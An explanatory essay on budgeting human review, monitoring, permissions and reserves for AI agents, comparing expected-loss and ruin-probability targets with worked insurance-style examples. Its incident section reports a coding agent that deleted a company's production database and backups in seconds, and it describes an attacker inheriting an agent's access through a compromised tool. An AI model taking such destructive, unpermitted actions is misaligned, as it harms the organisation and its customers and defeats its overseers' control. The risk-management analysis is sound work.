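# Should oversight budgets for AI agents target expected harm or the probability of ruin?

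## Oversight budgets and the risks they are meant to limit

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with outside effects, such as payments, database changes or messages, with little or no human approval. Companies and public bodies use agents to write and deploy code, answer customers, issue refunds and handle internal IT requests. When an action goes wrong, the loss tends to stay with the organisation that let the agent act, because vendors often disclaim liability (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*). That organisation's oversight budget is the limited money, reviewer time and permitted exposure it devotes to preventing or containing harm by its agents.

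An organisation with a limited oversight budget must choose between lowering its average loss and lowering the chance of a loss it would not survive. The first aim favours safeguards against frequent, modest errors, while the second favours safeguards against errors so rare that most organisations will never see one. Many safeguards serve both aims, so the disagreement is about what to fund when the two aims favour different safeguards.

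### How agents cause losses

A chatbot's bad answer does no harm until a person acts on it, but an agent can take the harmful action itself. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, formally defines an action with side effects by two conditions. The action must change something outside the agent, compared with doing nothing: a financial ledger, a stored database, a message to a third party, a legal commitment, a security permission or a live system. The agent must also be unable to reverse the change by itself, freely and at once. Payments, orders, emails and code deployments meet both conditions, while the agent's internal reasoning meets neither. Chen pairs each risky action with a "safe default", a less committing step towards the same end, such as saving a draft instead of sending the email.

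The damage an agent's wrong action can do depends heavily on what the agent has permission to access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, states that privileges "directly determine the level of risk" an agent can introduce. It gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to a firm's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor, seemingly low-risk tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and then alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm.

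An AI agent can cause serious harm without an attacker. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to founder Jer Crane's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had misinterpreted a routine task, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The cloud provider eventually recovered the data, but customers' operations had already suffered. The deletion took nine seconds, which is too short for anyone to notice and step in, so anything that could have prevented the loss had to be in place beforehand.

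### What the budget buys, and why it cannot buy a check on everything

The most visible part of an oversight budget is the time people spend approving or rejecting what an agent proposes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists deleting a database and making a payment above a preset amount as typical triggers for approval. The second component is monitoring, which covers logs, automated alarms and audits after the fact. It requires software and the attention of whoever reads the output.

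The budget should also include the agent's permissions, even though they may cost little. Every system the agent can write to, and every dollar it can spend without approval, adds to the exposure the organisation has chosen to accept. Tightening permissions reduces that exposure but usually makes the agent less useful.

An organisation can also hold reserves, which are money or other spare resources that can absorb losses before they become fatal. Reserves do not prevent losses, but they affect which losses the organisation survives. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) ties the reserve directly to permissions. Software puts a charge on each risky action and deducts it from a fixed amount of reserve capital. When the remaining capital does not cover the next charge, the software blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or passes the decision to a person.

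Having a person check every action would be the simplest policy, but it would take too much staff time. If a firm's agents perform 1 million actions a year, spending one minute on each would take about 16,700 hours, the work of some nine full-time staff, and cost $1m at $60 an hour. A minute may not be enough. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a quiz question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Anyone checking how the agents reached their answer would have had to read a log of 7,230 words.

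Checking everything would also remove much of the reason for using agents, which are useful because they can work unattended. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes this point even about effective oversight. More checking may not even improve safety, because reviewers tire and begin to approve by habit. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) document this problem in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and Turan (2026) models it in *Oversight Has a Capacity*.

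Organisations sort agents' actions by risk and check some of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for irreversible, novel or high-impact ones, with a limit on each reviewer's workload. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, did this for its own IT requests. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new software releases.

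Sorting actions first can greatly reduce the work of review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, the individual requests through which an agent uses outside software. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the firm with 1 million actions had the same mix, it would face 8,000 irreversible actions a year, and reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 1,300 hours, less than one full-time job. The labels may be unreliable, because Anthropic's own model, Claude, assigned them by looking at one call at a time. This kind of filter also helps only when it recognises the dangerous action in advance, which the PocketOS agent failed to do.

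### The vocabulary of loss

To compare safeguards, a firm needs to estimate how much its agents might cost it. A loss distribution lists the possible total losses for a year and the probability of each. Expected harm and the probability of ruin are different ways to summarize that distribution in one number.

Expected loss, or expected harm, is the average loss, calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible harm by its damage and adding up the results. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Introduction*, part of an online handbook on handing tasks to AI systems and other delegates, uses this sum as its measure of risk but warns that the result is only as good as the estimates used. In the example from the framework's *Glossary*, a 0.001 chance of leaking data worth $50,000 counts as $50. IMDA defines risk more loosely, as a function of likelihood and impact. Multiplying the two is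 one such function, and much of the dispute over oversight budgets is about whether it is the right one.

Ruin is a loss from which a party cannot recover, such as one larger than a firm's reserve. The probability of ruin is the chance that this happens within a stated period, or ever. The example below shows how much the period matters.

Banks and insurers also use two measures of extreme losses. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a firm has only a stated small probability of exceeding, such as 1% a year. A firm with a 1% VaR of $2m has a 99% chance of losing $2m or less this year, but the VaR is the same whether the firm would lose $3m or $300m in the remaining 1% of cases. Expected shortfall (ES, also called CVaR) does reflect the size of those losses, because it is the average loss in a stated worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 1% of years.

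The gap is widest when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme losses become rarer more slowly than exponentially. Suppose two firms each have a loss above $1m in one year out of ten. At the first, every further $1m makes a loss ten times rarer, so a loss above $10m happens once in 10 billion years and the firm can ignore it. At the second, a loss ten times larger is only a hundred times rarer, so a loss above $10m happens once in 1,000 years. The two firms could have similar loss records for decades.

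A single action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect at an acceptable cost. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to move, with one that emails people outside the organisation. An irreversible action need not be ruinous, and most emails sent in error are only embarrassing. But reversibility limits how bad a mistake can become. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations, in a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards mature. Ruin is irreversible for the whole firm, because the firm has no later years in which to earn the money back.

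### Two failures, two safeguards

An example shows the difference between expected harm and the probability of ruin. A firm's agents take 1 million actions a year, and the firm holds $25m in reserve. Failure A, such as a mistaken refund, occurs in 1 action in 1,000 and costs $1,000. Failure B, such as destroying records that all the firm's customers depend on, occurs in 1 action in 100 million and costs $100m.

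A happens about 1,000 times a year and B about once a century, but each has an expected loss of $1m a year. A costs between $0.9m and $1.1m in nearly every year, and the firm pays for it out of income. B costs nothing in 99 years out of 100 and four times the reserve in the other year.

The firm has an oversight budget of $1m a year and is considering two safeguards. Safeguard X, perhaps a second check on refunds, costs $300,000 and halves A. Safeguard Y, perhaps isolated backups and narrower deletion rights, costs $950,000 and caps the damage from B at $10m. Together they cost $1.25m, so the firm can buy only one.

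| | No safeguard | Safeguard X | Safeguard Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of safeguard, per year | $0 | $300,000 | $950,000 |
| Expected loss, per year | $2,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Expected loss plus cost | $2,000,000 | $1,800,000 | $2,050,000 |
| Chance of ruin, per year | about 1% | about 1% | about 1 in 6 million |

X is the better choice on expected loss. It costs $300,000 and saves an average of $500,000 a year, so the firm comes out $200,000 ahead. Y saves $900,000 but costs $950,000, so the firm would do slightly better on average by buying nothing. This assumes that the firm can use unspent money elsewhere. If the $1m could be spent only on oversight, Y would be the better choice on expected loss too, because it prevents more of the loss.

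If the aim is to minimize the probability of ruin, Y is clearly the better choice. X does nothing about B, so a firm that buys X still has about a 1% chance each year of a loss that it cannot pay. With Y in place, one occurrence of B costs $10m and two cost $20m, both within the reserve. Ruin would take three occurrences in the same year, and the chance of that is well under one in a million. However, Y leaves the firm $250,000 a year worse off on average than X would, which is the difference between the two totals in the table.

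Without Y, a firm that faces a 1% chance of ruin each year has about a 9.5% chance of ruin within ten years. If the firm buys Y and refills the reserve every year, the ten-year chance is about 1 in 600,000. If it buys Y but never refills the reserve, three occurrences spread over the decade are enough to ruin it, and the chance rises to about 1 in 6,500, which is still some 600 times lower than without Y.

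The numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. Xu and colleagues, who propose a way of pricing insurance for agents, used simulations, software traces and records of other cyber incidents because there were no histories of settled claims for AI agents yet. The firm could work out the rate of A from its own records within weeks, but it would learn almost nothing from them about B, which it should expect to see once in a hundred years. The example also assumes that each action's outcome is independent of the others. In a common-cause failure, one fault, such as a flaw in a shared model, makes many agents fail together. Such failures would make three occurrences of B in one year far more likely than the table shows.

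There are four main positions on what the firm should target. One is to minimise expected harm by buying the safeguards that save the most on average after their own cost. Another is to keep the probability of ruin below a stated level and compare averages only among the options that meet that limit. A third is to limit expected shortfall by spending where it most reduces the average loss in the worst years, without treating bankruptcy as a special threshold. The last is to set an exposure cap, which limits the largest loss that any action, agent or event can cause, without estimating how likely that loss is.

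## The case for minimising expected harm

The main argument for minimising expected harm is that any other rule prevents less harm, on average, for the same money. An organisation that follows this rule treats a 1% chance of losing $1m the same as a certain loss of $10,000, which can look careless about disasters.

Suppose one team spends $50,000 to prevent a rare failure with an expected loss of $10,000, while another team lacks the $50,000 it needs to prevent $200,000 of routine errors. Moving the money would lower expected harm by $190,000 at no extra cost. If customers bear the losses, there is also a moral case for moving it, because a customer who loses $1,000 to a routine error is as badly off as one who loses $1,000 in a disaster.

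### Adding up losses and dividing the budget

The expected total of several losses is the sum of their expected values, regardless of how the losses depend on one another. Suppose two agents each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $1m loss. Their combined expected loss is $20,000 a year, whether they fail independently or run on the same model and always fail together. The chance that both fail in the same year, however, is 1 in 10,000 in the first case and 1 in 100 in the second. A firm can therefore target expected loss without knowing how its agents' failures are related. To target the probability of ruin, it would need that information, which is hard to find out.

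The same property means that the agents' expected losses add up to the total, so a manager can see which agent or kind of failure contributes the most.

Dividing the loss this way leads to a single rule for spending. If L_i(x_i) is the expected loss from harm i after the firm spends x_i on preventing it, the firm wants to minimise the sum of L_i(x_i) + x_i over all harms. If each further dollar removes less expected loss than the one before, the firm should keep spending on each harm until the next dollar removes one dollar of expected loss. If the budget runs out before that point, the last dollar should remove the same amount of expected loss wherever the firm spends it. If it removed $5 of expected loss from refund errors but only $2 from data leaks, moving a dollar from leaks to refunds would lower the total by $3.

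*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) applies the rule in steps of $1m. A company would lose $100m if attackers breached a certain database, and the chance of a breach is 20%, so the expected loss is $20m. The first $1m of security halves the chance, which cuts the expected loss by $10m. The second cuts it by about $3.3m, the third by about $1.7m and the fourth by exactly $1m. A fifth would cut it by only about $0.7m, which is less than it costs, so the company stops at $4m.

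When losses are many, small and independent, the average is also a good forecast of what the firm will pay. In failure A, the number of mistaken refunds in a year has a mean of 1,000 and a variance of 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999 = 999, so its standard deviation is about 32. At $1,000 each, the yearly total has a mean of $1m and a standard deviation of about $32,000, or roughly 3% of the mean. Minimising the average therefore minimises the firm's actual bill, and the firm has little reason to care about any other feature of the distribution.

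Failure B, the destruction of customer records, also has an expected loss of $1m a year, but its standard deviation is about $10m, ten times the mean. In almost every year, the firm's actual loss will be far from the average. The case for minimising expected harm is much weaker here, and it depends on the firm being able to absorb the loss in a bad year.

### Pricing each part of a system

The Delegation Risk Framework applies this accounting to an AI system by listing each component's harm modes, the ways its task can go wrong. Its example is a research assistant made of three agents: a summariser that reads papers, a deployer that puts code into use, and a coordinator that assigns the work.

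| Component | Harm mode | Probability | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Misrepresents a paper's findings | 0.02 | $5,000 | $100 |
| Summariser | Leaks proprietary data | 0.001 | $50,000 | $50 |
| Code deployer | Deploys buggy code | 0.05 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Code deployer | Deploys malicious code | 0.0001 | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Coordinator | Sends a task to the wrong agent | 0.01 | $2,000 | $20 |
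| Coordinator | Grants excessive permissions | 0.005 | $100,000 | $500 |

The components come to $150, $1,100 and $520, a total of $1,770. The organisation in the example accepts up to $2,000 of expected harm a month, so the system is within the limit, although the code deployer alone uses 55% of it. This comparison is valid only if the probabilities are monthly. Under the framework, the organisation could reduce the deployer's share by checking the code before deployment, narrowing the deployer's permissions, or giving the job to a person.

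It then adds a verifier that catches 99% of malicious deployments, which cuts that line from $100 to $1, and gives the new total as $671. That total is correct only if the $1,000 risk from buggy code also disappears; changing only the malicious-deployment line gives $1,671. A verifier that saves $99 a month is worth buying only if it costs less than that, while one that also stopped every bug would be worth up to $1,099 a month. With the table as it stands, the first place to look for savings under the marginal rule is ordinary bugs, followed by the coordinator's habit of granting excessive permissions.

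In the table, misrepresenting a paper and deploying malicious code both have an expected harm of $100, so anyone minimising expected harm has to treat them as equal. The organisation should expect to pay $5,000 for a misrepresented paper about once in four years, and $1m for malicious code about once in 800 years. Treating the two as equal is reasonable for an organisation that could pay the $1m and keep operating.

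Expected losses add up even when failures depend on one another, but each component's estimate must still reflect how it operates within the whole system. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Optimization* includes "interaction terms" for this reason. If the coordinator grants the deployer too much access, a bad deployment can do more damage, and testing the deployer alone would miss this. The same page recommends checking how the best plan changes if the damage or the probabilities are twice as high as estimated.

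### Choosing how much to automate

A firm can reduce the loss from an agent's mistakes by making fewer of them or by stopping more of them before they take effect. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the two with this formula for the expected loss per decision:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, for example by misjudging a loan application. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. The formula assumes that harm comes only from failures that someone or something acts on, and that the level of automation does not change how often the system fails.

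Srivastava and Sah set A equal to the highest of three scores: how much the system decides by itself, how hard it is for a person to override, and how slowly people detect its failures. A system that needs approval for each action still counts as highly automated if nobody could stop it afterwards. The middle factor is the useful one for an oversight budget. If every bad output that goes into effect causes harm, the factor is the share of bad outputs that go into effect. A firm can measure that share and reduce it with approval steps or a faster off switch.

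The worked example is a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and a failure that gets through costs $50,000 on average. With almost full automation, 85% of failures get through, causing an expected 25.5 harmful decisions and $1.275m in losses a month. With human review of the larger approvals, 15% get through, and the expected loss falls to $225,000. The review costs $100,000 a month and reduces expected losses by $1.05m, for a net saving of $950,000.

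Because the factors multiply, the value of one safeguard depends on which others are already in place. In this example, reducing the model's failure rate from 3% of applications to 2% would save $425,000 a month without human review but only $75,000 with it. Srivastava and Sah conclude that firms with highly automated systems should shift spending from model accuracy to deployment controls. A firm that evaluated the two safeguards separately and added the savings would count some prevented losses twice.

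The total cost of a decision is the cost of running the system and overseeing it, plus the expected loss. Under the marginal rule, the firm should give the system more autonomy until the money saved by the next small step equals the expected loss that step adds. The best level of automation is lower when failures are more frequent or more severe, and when oversight is cheaper. This level is certain to minimise total cost only if costs and the spread of harm are suitably curved (convex) functions of the level of automation, and nobody knows yet whether they are. Srivastava and Sah leave measuring these functions to future work.

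*Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI* provides some evidence on the middle factor by applying the same decomposition to 203 incidents in finance from 1998 to 2025. Failures were 5.76 times more likely to cause harm in highly automated systems than in systems under human supervision, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.53 to 8.37. The direction is plausible, but the size is very uncertain. The incidents come from a public database, and such databases seldom include failures that a reviewer quietly caught. The estimated return on oversight spending, from a case study of the trading firm Knight Capital, ranges from 0.8 to 11.7 times depending on the assumptions, so a firm could use it to justify either a small oversight budget or a large one.

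The severity factor leaves out more information than the other two. The lender's average of $50,000 could mean that nearly every harmful decision costs about that much, or that 999 in 1,000 cost nothing and the last one costs $50m. In the second case, the lender would lose $50m about once in 18 years even with human review in place, yet the formula would recommend the same budget for both.

### Deciding which actions to review

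An average for a whole system is too coarse for a reviewer to use in choosing which of today's actions to check. Xu and colleagues estimate the expected loss for each job, using a method they call trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the log of an agent's messages and tool calls. In their account, automation is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the risk that remains with the user.

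The method sorts each action in the log into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. It then scores the action on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent is, how early it comes in the job, and how clearly the log would tie a loss to the agent. Irreversibility multiplies the other factors, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The method combines the scores, giving extra weight to the worst actions, to estimate the probability of a claim. It multiplies that probability by the likely damage for that customer to get the expected loss. The software triggers a review only when the loss the review is expected to prevent exceeds the review's cost.

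In one worked example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then converts a live database. Six of its ten steps only read files and add nothing to the risk. The conversion overwrites live records without a trial run and raises the estimated probability of failure from about 6% to 23%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss for the whole job is $6,453. Xu and colleagues put a typical coding company's cost per review at $80, so a review before the conversion would pay for itself if it prevented just over 1% of that loss.

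Tests of log-based pricing used 25,000 simulated jobs and 1,000 logs from real coding agents. In the simulation, an insurer that charged every customer of a product the same price missed the true expected loss by $17,700 per job on average. Pricing from the logs cut the error to $569. Some of this improvement came from the simulation's design, because it generated each log from the same failure probability that the method then had to estimate.

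On the real logs, reviewing only where the expected saving exceeded the cost meant reviewing 18.8% of jobs, and it cut the average loss in the worst 5% of jobs by 72%, to about $3,100. A simpler policy of reviewing whenever the agent deleted something, changed a database or moved money covered 25.7% of jobs and left that average at about $5,000. A panel of AI reviewers also reduced it to about $3,100, but reviewed 51.3% of jobs.

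This is the best evidence for targeting expected loss, because a rule based only on averages also removed most of the extreme losses. Large potential damage raises a job's expected loss, so the rule sends reviewers to many of the jobs that could go badly wrong. But only the agents' behaviour came from logs, while scenario-based rules supplied both the dollar losses and the share of loss that a review prevents. A second expert accepted 295 of 300 sampled labels unchanged, which supports the reasoning behind the labels more than the dollar amounts. The extreme losses in this test were also in the thousands of dollars, so the result is weak evidence about losses that could close a firm.

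### How large the budget should be

The marginal rule has a longer history in computer security, where it also gave an answer about the size of the whole budget. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm that can spend money to protect one set of information. Without further spending, an attack succeeds with probability v. The potential loss is L, which already takes into account how likely an attack is, so the expected loss is vL. After the firm spends z, the probability of a breach falls to S(z, v). The firm chooses z to maximise its net benefit:

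[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

At the best level of spending, the last dollar removes one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of the function S, this level is below 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss.

The number can be derived from one of the two families, in which every further dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. Then S = v × e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is, and the best level of spending is ln(kvL)/k. As a fraction of the expected loss vL, this is ln(u)/u, with u = kvL. The fraction is largest when u = e, where it equals 1/e. The best budget is therefore largest relative to the expected loss when security is moderately effective, because a little is enough when it works very well and little is worth buying when it works badly.

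For the same reason, it is not always best to spend the most on the most vulnerable assets. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending pays only if the vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. By analogy, if an agent fails at a task most of the time, the firm may do better to take the task away from it than to supervise it.

According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), later work extended the 37% ceiling to every case in which S is "log-convex" in spending, meaning that the percentage of the remaining risk that each further dollar removes never rises. But Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed cases that satisfy all the original assumptions and in which the firm should spend up to 50% of the expected loss. If one technical condition is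 relaxed, the share can approach 100%. These cases resemble threats that a firm can remove completely for a fixed sum.

Some safeguards for agents remove a risk all at once. Withdrawing an agent's permission to delete a database, for example, eliminates the risk that it will do so, but makes the agent less useful. The 37% ceiling also assumes that the firm is adding to an existing security system, whereas a firm deploying its first agents may have to pay for a whole monitoring system before it gets any benefit. The ceiling is therefore a reasonable first check on a proposal to add more reviewers, but a poor reason to reject a change in permissions.

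### When the average is a sound guide

Gordon and Loeb assume a risk-neutral firm, which cares only about the average result. Such a firm is indifferent between an investment with equal chances of returning $40,000 or $60,000 and one with equal chances of gaining $200,000 or losing $100,000, because both average $50,000. They consider this assumption realistic for most security decisions, but they exclude "circumstances where a loss could be catastrophic" and cases in which one investment protects several sets of information with correlated risks. Much of the worry about AI agents concerns these excluded cases.

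Minimising expected harm requires a finite mean loss that the firm can estimate. If extreme losses are common enough, the mean is infinite, and the average of past losses keeps growing as the records get longer. Even when the mean is finite, a firm may see too few failures to estimate it. After n occurrences of a failure, the typical relative error in its estimated rate is about 1/√n. A single firm would need 1,000 years to see failure B ten times, and the error would still be about 32%. A thousand similar firms that shared their records would see ten occurrences in a year, so pooling data helps more than better analysis inside one firm. Small errors can also change the decision. If B occurred once in 78 years instead of once in 100, isolated backups would beat the refund check on expected loss too.

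Estimation also requires that past jobs resemble future ones. Xu and colleagues restrict their method to agents with a defined role, meaning fixed tasks and limited permissions, because a general-purpose agent does not build up a comparable history. A refund agent easily meets this condition, but an agent that sets its own goals during a project does not.

Losses must also be small compared with the reserve. The Delegation Risk Framework relies on expected loss but acknowledges that insurers care about variance too. In the framework's *Delegation Accounting*, an insurer quotes a premium of $45,000 to a client with an expected loss of $5,000 a year and an organisation so tangled that the true figure could be as high as $37,000. In its *The Insurer's Dilemma*, an insurer compares two risks with the same expected loss of $50,000, and offers less cover for the one with a maximum loss of $10m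 than for the one with a maximum of $100,000. The rules for users in the framework's *Quick Reference* make a similar exception by requiring human review of any decision that could do more than $10,000 of damage, however unlikely that damage is.

A defender of expected harm can reply that the premium already reflects an insurer's worries, and that a firm can treat the premium as another cost to minimise. This works when someone will sell the insurance at a price the firm can afford. That price can be far above the expected loss. For the database conversion, Xu and colleagues calculate a premium of $12,324, nearly twice the expected loss, including about $5,500 as a charge for extreme outcomes. When they removed that kind of charge from all premiums in a simulation, premiums covered the insurer's claims in only a few percent of trials, compared with about 80% under a heavy charge. The simulated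 insurer had no capital except its premiums, and an actor without other capital cannot plan by the average loss.

Finally, the firm must be able to recover after each loss. The savings from minimising expected harm build up over many decisions and years, and good years have to pay for bad ones. A firm that pays out $1,000 for a mistaken refund can carry on as before. A ruined firm has no later years in which to make up its losses, so a firm that could be ruined has to count the loss of its future as part of the harm.

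## The case for limiting the probability of ruin

A risk can look attractive when averaged over many firms even if it would destroy many of those that kept taking it. Suppose a firm could save $1.2m a year by reviewing its agents' work less, but would then have a 1% chance each year of losing $100m. The saving exceeds the expected loss by $200,000. If 1,000 firms did this for one year, they would save $1.2bn in total, about ten would lose $100m each, and the group would gain about $200m overall.

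A single firm with a reserve of $25m faces the same odds every year. Its chance of suffering the loss is about 26% within 30 years and 63% within a century. The savings stop when the loss comes, and even if the firm added every dollar saved to its reserve, it would need about 63 years to reach $100m. The chance of suffering the loss before then is 47%. The group's average is correct, but it is useful only if the 990 firms that avoid the loss pay for the ten that don't, and a firm without insurance or a rich parent company has no such arrangement.

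This is the reason to limit the chance of ruin first and compare averages second.

### From insurance to safety first

Insurers were the first to work out the mathematics of ruin. In 1903 the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg described an insurer's reserve as a running balance that premiums raise and claims lower, and studied the chance that it would ever fall below zero. Another Swede, Harald Cramér, took up the work in the 1930s, and the standard model is named after both men.

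The economist A. D. Roy applied a similar idea to investment in 1952 with his "safety-first" rule. Roy's investor sets a disaster level d, a result that must be avoided before anything else is considered, and tries to minimise the chance of falling to it. If the investor knows only the mean m and standard deviation σ of each option, then by Chebyshev's inequality that chance is at most σ²/(m − d)². The investor should therefore choose the option with the largest (m − d)/σ.

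Suppose a firm would fail if its agents lost it $3m in a year, so d is −$3m. A wide deployment earns $5m on average with a standard deviation of $4m, and a narrow one earns $3m with a standard deviation of $1.5m. The ratio is 2 for the wide deployment, so its chance of disaster is at most 25%, and 4 for the narrow one, so its chance is at most about 6%. Under Roy's rule, the firm chooses the narrow deployment and gives up $2m a year in average earnings.

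The true chances are usually much lower than these ceilings. The rule also requires a reliable estimate of the standard deviation, which a firm cannot get from its records if most of that deviation comes from a rare failure.

Roy's rule makes the probability of disaster as low as possible, no matter what has to be given up. A more practical version sets a limit on that probability and then maximises the average outcome within it, much as European insurers must hold enough capital to cover their losses in 99.5% of years. The limit has to be above zero, because a limit of zero would rule out almost any deployment and leads to paradoxes.

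### The Cramér–Lundberg model

The model follows a reserve through time. It starts at u, grows steadily at rate c, and drops whenever a loss occurs. If S(t) is the sum of all losses up to time t, the reserve at that time is

U(t) = u + ct − S(t)

Losses arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year. Their sizes X are independent draws from one distribution with mean μ, so the expected loss is λμ a year. Annual income c exceeds the expected loss by a proportion θ, the safety margin, so c = (1 + θ)λμ.

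| Term | For an insurer | For a fleet of agents |
|---|---|---|
| u | Starting reserve | Money available to absorb the agents' losses |
| λ | Claims per year | Harmful incidents per year |
| X, with mean μ | Size of a claim | Cost of an incident |
| c | Premium income | Earnings from the agents that the firm adds to the reserve each year |
| θ | Safety margin | How far that income exceeds the expected loss |

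A fleet that causes 100 harmful incidents a year at an average of $10,000 each has an expected loss of $1m a year. With θ = 0.2, the firm adds $1.2m a year to the reserve, so the reserve grows by $200,000 a year on average. Reviewers who stop some incidents lower λ, which widens the margin if income stays the same. Tighter permissions mainly lower the largest values of X.

ψ(u) is the probability that a reserve starting at u ever falls below zero. If θ is zero, ruin is eventually certain, however large the reserve, because the balance has no upward drift and its random swings keep getting wider. With a positive margin but no starting reserve, the probability of ruin is 1/(1 + θ), or 83% in the example, whatever the distribution of losses. A fleet twice as large, with twice the incidents and twice the income, has the same ψ(u) for the same reserve. But ruin would tend to come sooner, so ψ(u)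 alone doesn't show how urgent the problem is.

### Lundberg's bound

The effect of a larger reserve depends on a number R, the adjustment coefficient. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) defines it as the positive solution of

λ(E[exp(RX)] − 1) = cR

We can explain this equation by giving each possible balance U a weight of exp(−RU), which is small when the reserve is large and rises steeply as the reserve shrinks. Income lowers the weight and losses raise it. R is the value at which the two effects cancel, so the expected weight stays at its starting value of exp(−Ru).

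At the moment of ruin the balance is negative, so the weight is above 1. The weight is never below zero in any other case. If the probability of ruin were greater than exp(−Ru), the ruined cases alone would push the expected weight above exp(−Ru), which is impossible. This gives Lundberg's bound:

ψ(u) ≤ exp(−Ru)

Each addition of the same size to the reserve therefore divides the bound by the same factor. If losses follow an exponential distribution, and we measure money in units of the average loss so that μ = 1, then R = θ/(1 + θ) and the exact probability is

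ψ(u) = (1/(1 + θ)) × exp(−θu/(1 + θ))

With θ = 0.2, R is 1/6. The fleet with an average loss of $10,000 has about a 3% chance of ever being ruined if it starts with $200,000, or 20 average losses. If it starts with $1m, or 100 average losses, the chance is about 5 in 100 million. Every further $138,000 in reserve makes ruin ten times less likely.

A firm can also use the bound in reverse, as *On multivariate modifications of Cramer Lundberg risk model with constant intensities* (2018) does to find the income an insurer needs. The firm can then calculate a budget from the chance of ruin it will accept. Suppose the fleet's owner has $200,000 and will accept a 1% chance. Setting exp(−20R) equal to 0.01 gives R = 0.23, and the equation for R then gives a required margin of about 30%. The owner would have to add $1.3m a year to the reserve, or cut the expected loss until $1.2m a year gave the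 same margin.

### When one loss can exceed the reserve

Lundberg's bound requires E[exp(RX)] to be finite for some positive R. In a heavy-tailed distribution, large losses are too common for any such R to exist, so the bound does not apply.

Consider losses for which the chance of exceeding x is (1 + x)^−2. The average loss is still 1, so the fleet's expected loss is still $1m a year, and a firm that minimised expected harm would see no difference from the exponential case. The probability of ruin, however, is very different. For a wide class of heavy-tailed losses, Embrechts and Veraverbeke (1982), in *Estimates for the probability of ruin*, derived the leading approximation for large reserves:

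ψ(u) ≈ (λ/(c − λμ)) × ∫ P(X > y) dy, with the integral running from u to infinity

A rough argument leads to the same formula. Without an unusually large loss, the reserve grows by about c − λμ a year, so after t years it is about u + (c − λμ)t. A single loss causes ruin if it exceeds that amount. Adding up the chance of such a loss over all future times gives the integral. For the distribution above, the integral comes to 1/(θ(1 + u)).

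| Starting reserve | Exponential losses | Heavy-tailed losses, approximation | Heavy-tailed losses, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 (u = 20) | 3% | 24% | 30% |
| $1m (u = 100) | 5 in 100 million | 5% | 7% |
| $10m (u = 1,000) | Practically zero | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The approximation underestimates the chance of ruin for small reserves because it leaves out the ordinary losses that wear the reserve down before the large one arrives. It is still good enough to show how little extra money helps, since a reserve ten times larger makes ruin only about ten times less likely. To reduce the chance of ruin to 5 in 100 million, the firm would need a reserve of about 100 million times the average loss, or $1 trillion.

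The two fleets also fail in different ways. With exponential losses, a single loss of 100 times the average almost never happens, so ruin at u = 100 takes a long run of bad luck, during which managers could notice the balance falling and act. With heavy-tailed losses, about one loss in 10,000 is that large. One very large loss accounts for nearly the whole fall in the balance, which *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) calls the principle of a single big jump. The balance may look healthy until then, so a rule such as "cut back the agents when half the reserve is gone" gives little protection.

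A firm with heavy-tailed losses should therefore spend on reducing its largest losses before it spends on reserves. Suppose the firm restricts its agents' permissions so that no incident can cost more than $100,000, ten times the average. This lowers the expected loss by only 9%, or about $91,000 a year, so someone minimising expected harm would pay no more than that for it. But the restriction nearly eliminates the risk of ruin. R now exists, at about 0.14, and with a $1m reserve and the same income, Lundberg's bound puts the chance of ruin below one in a million, compared with 7% without the restriction.

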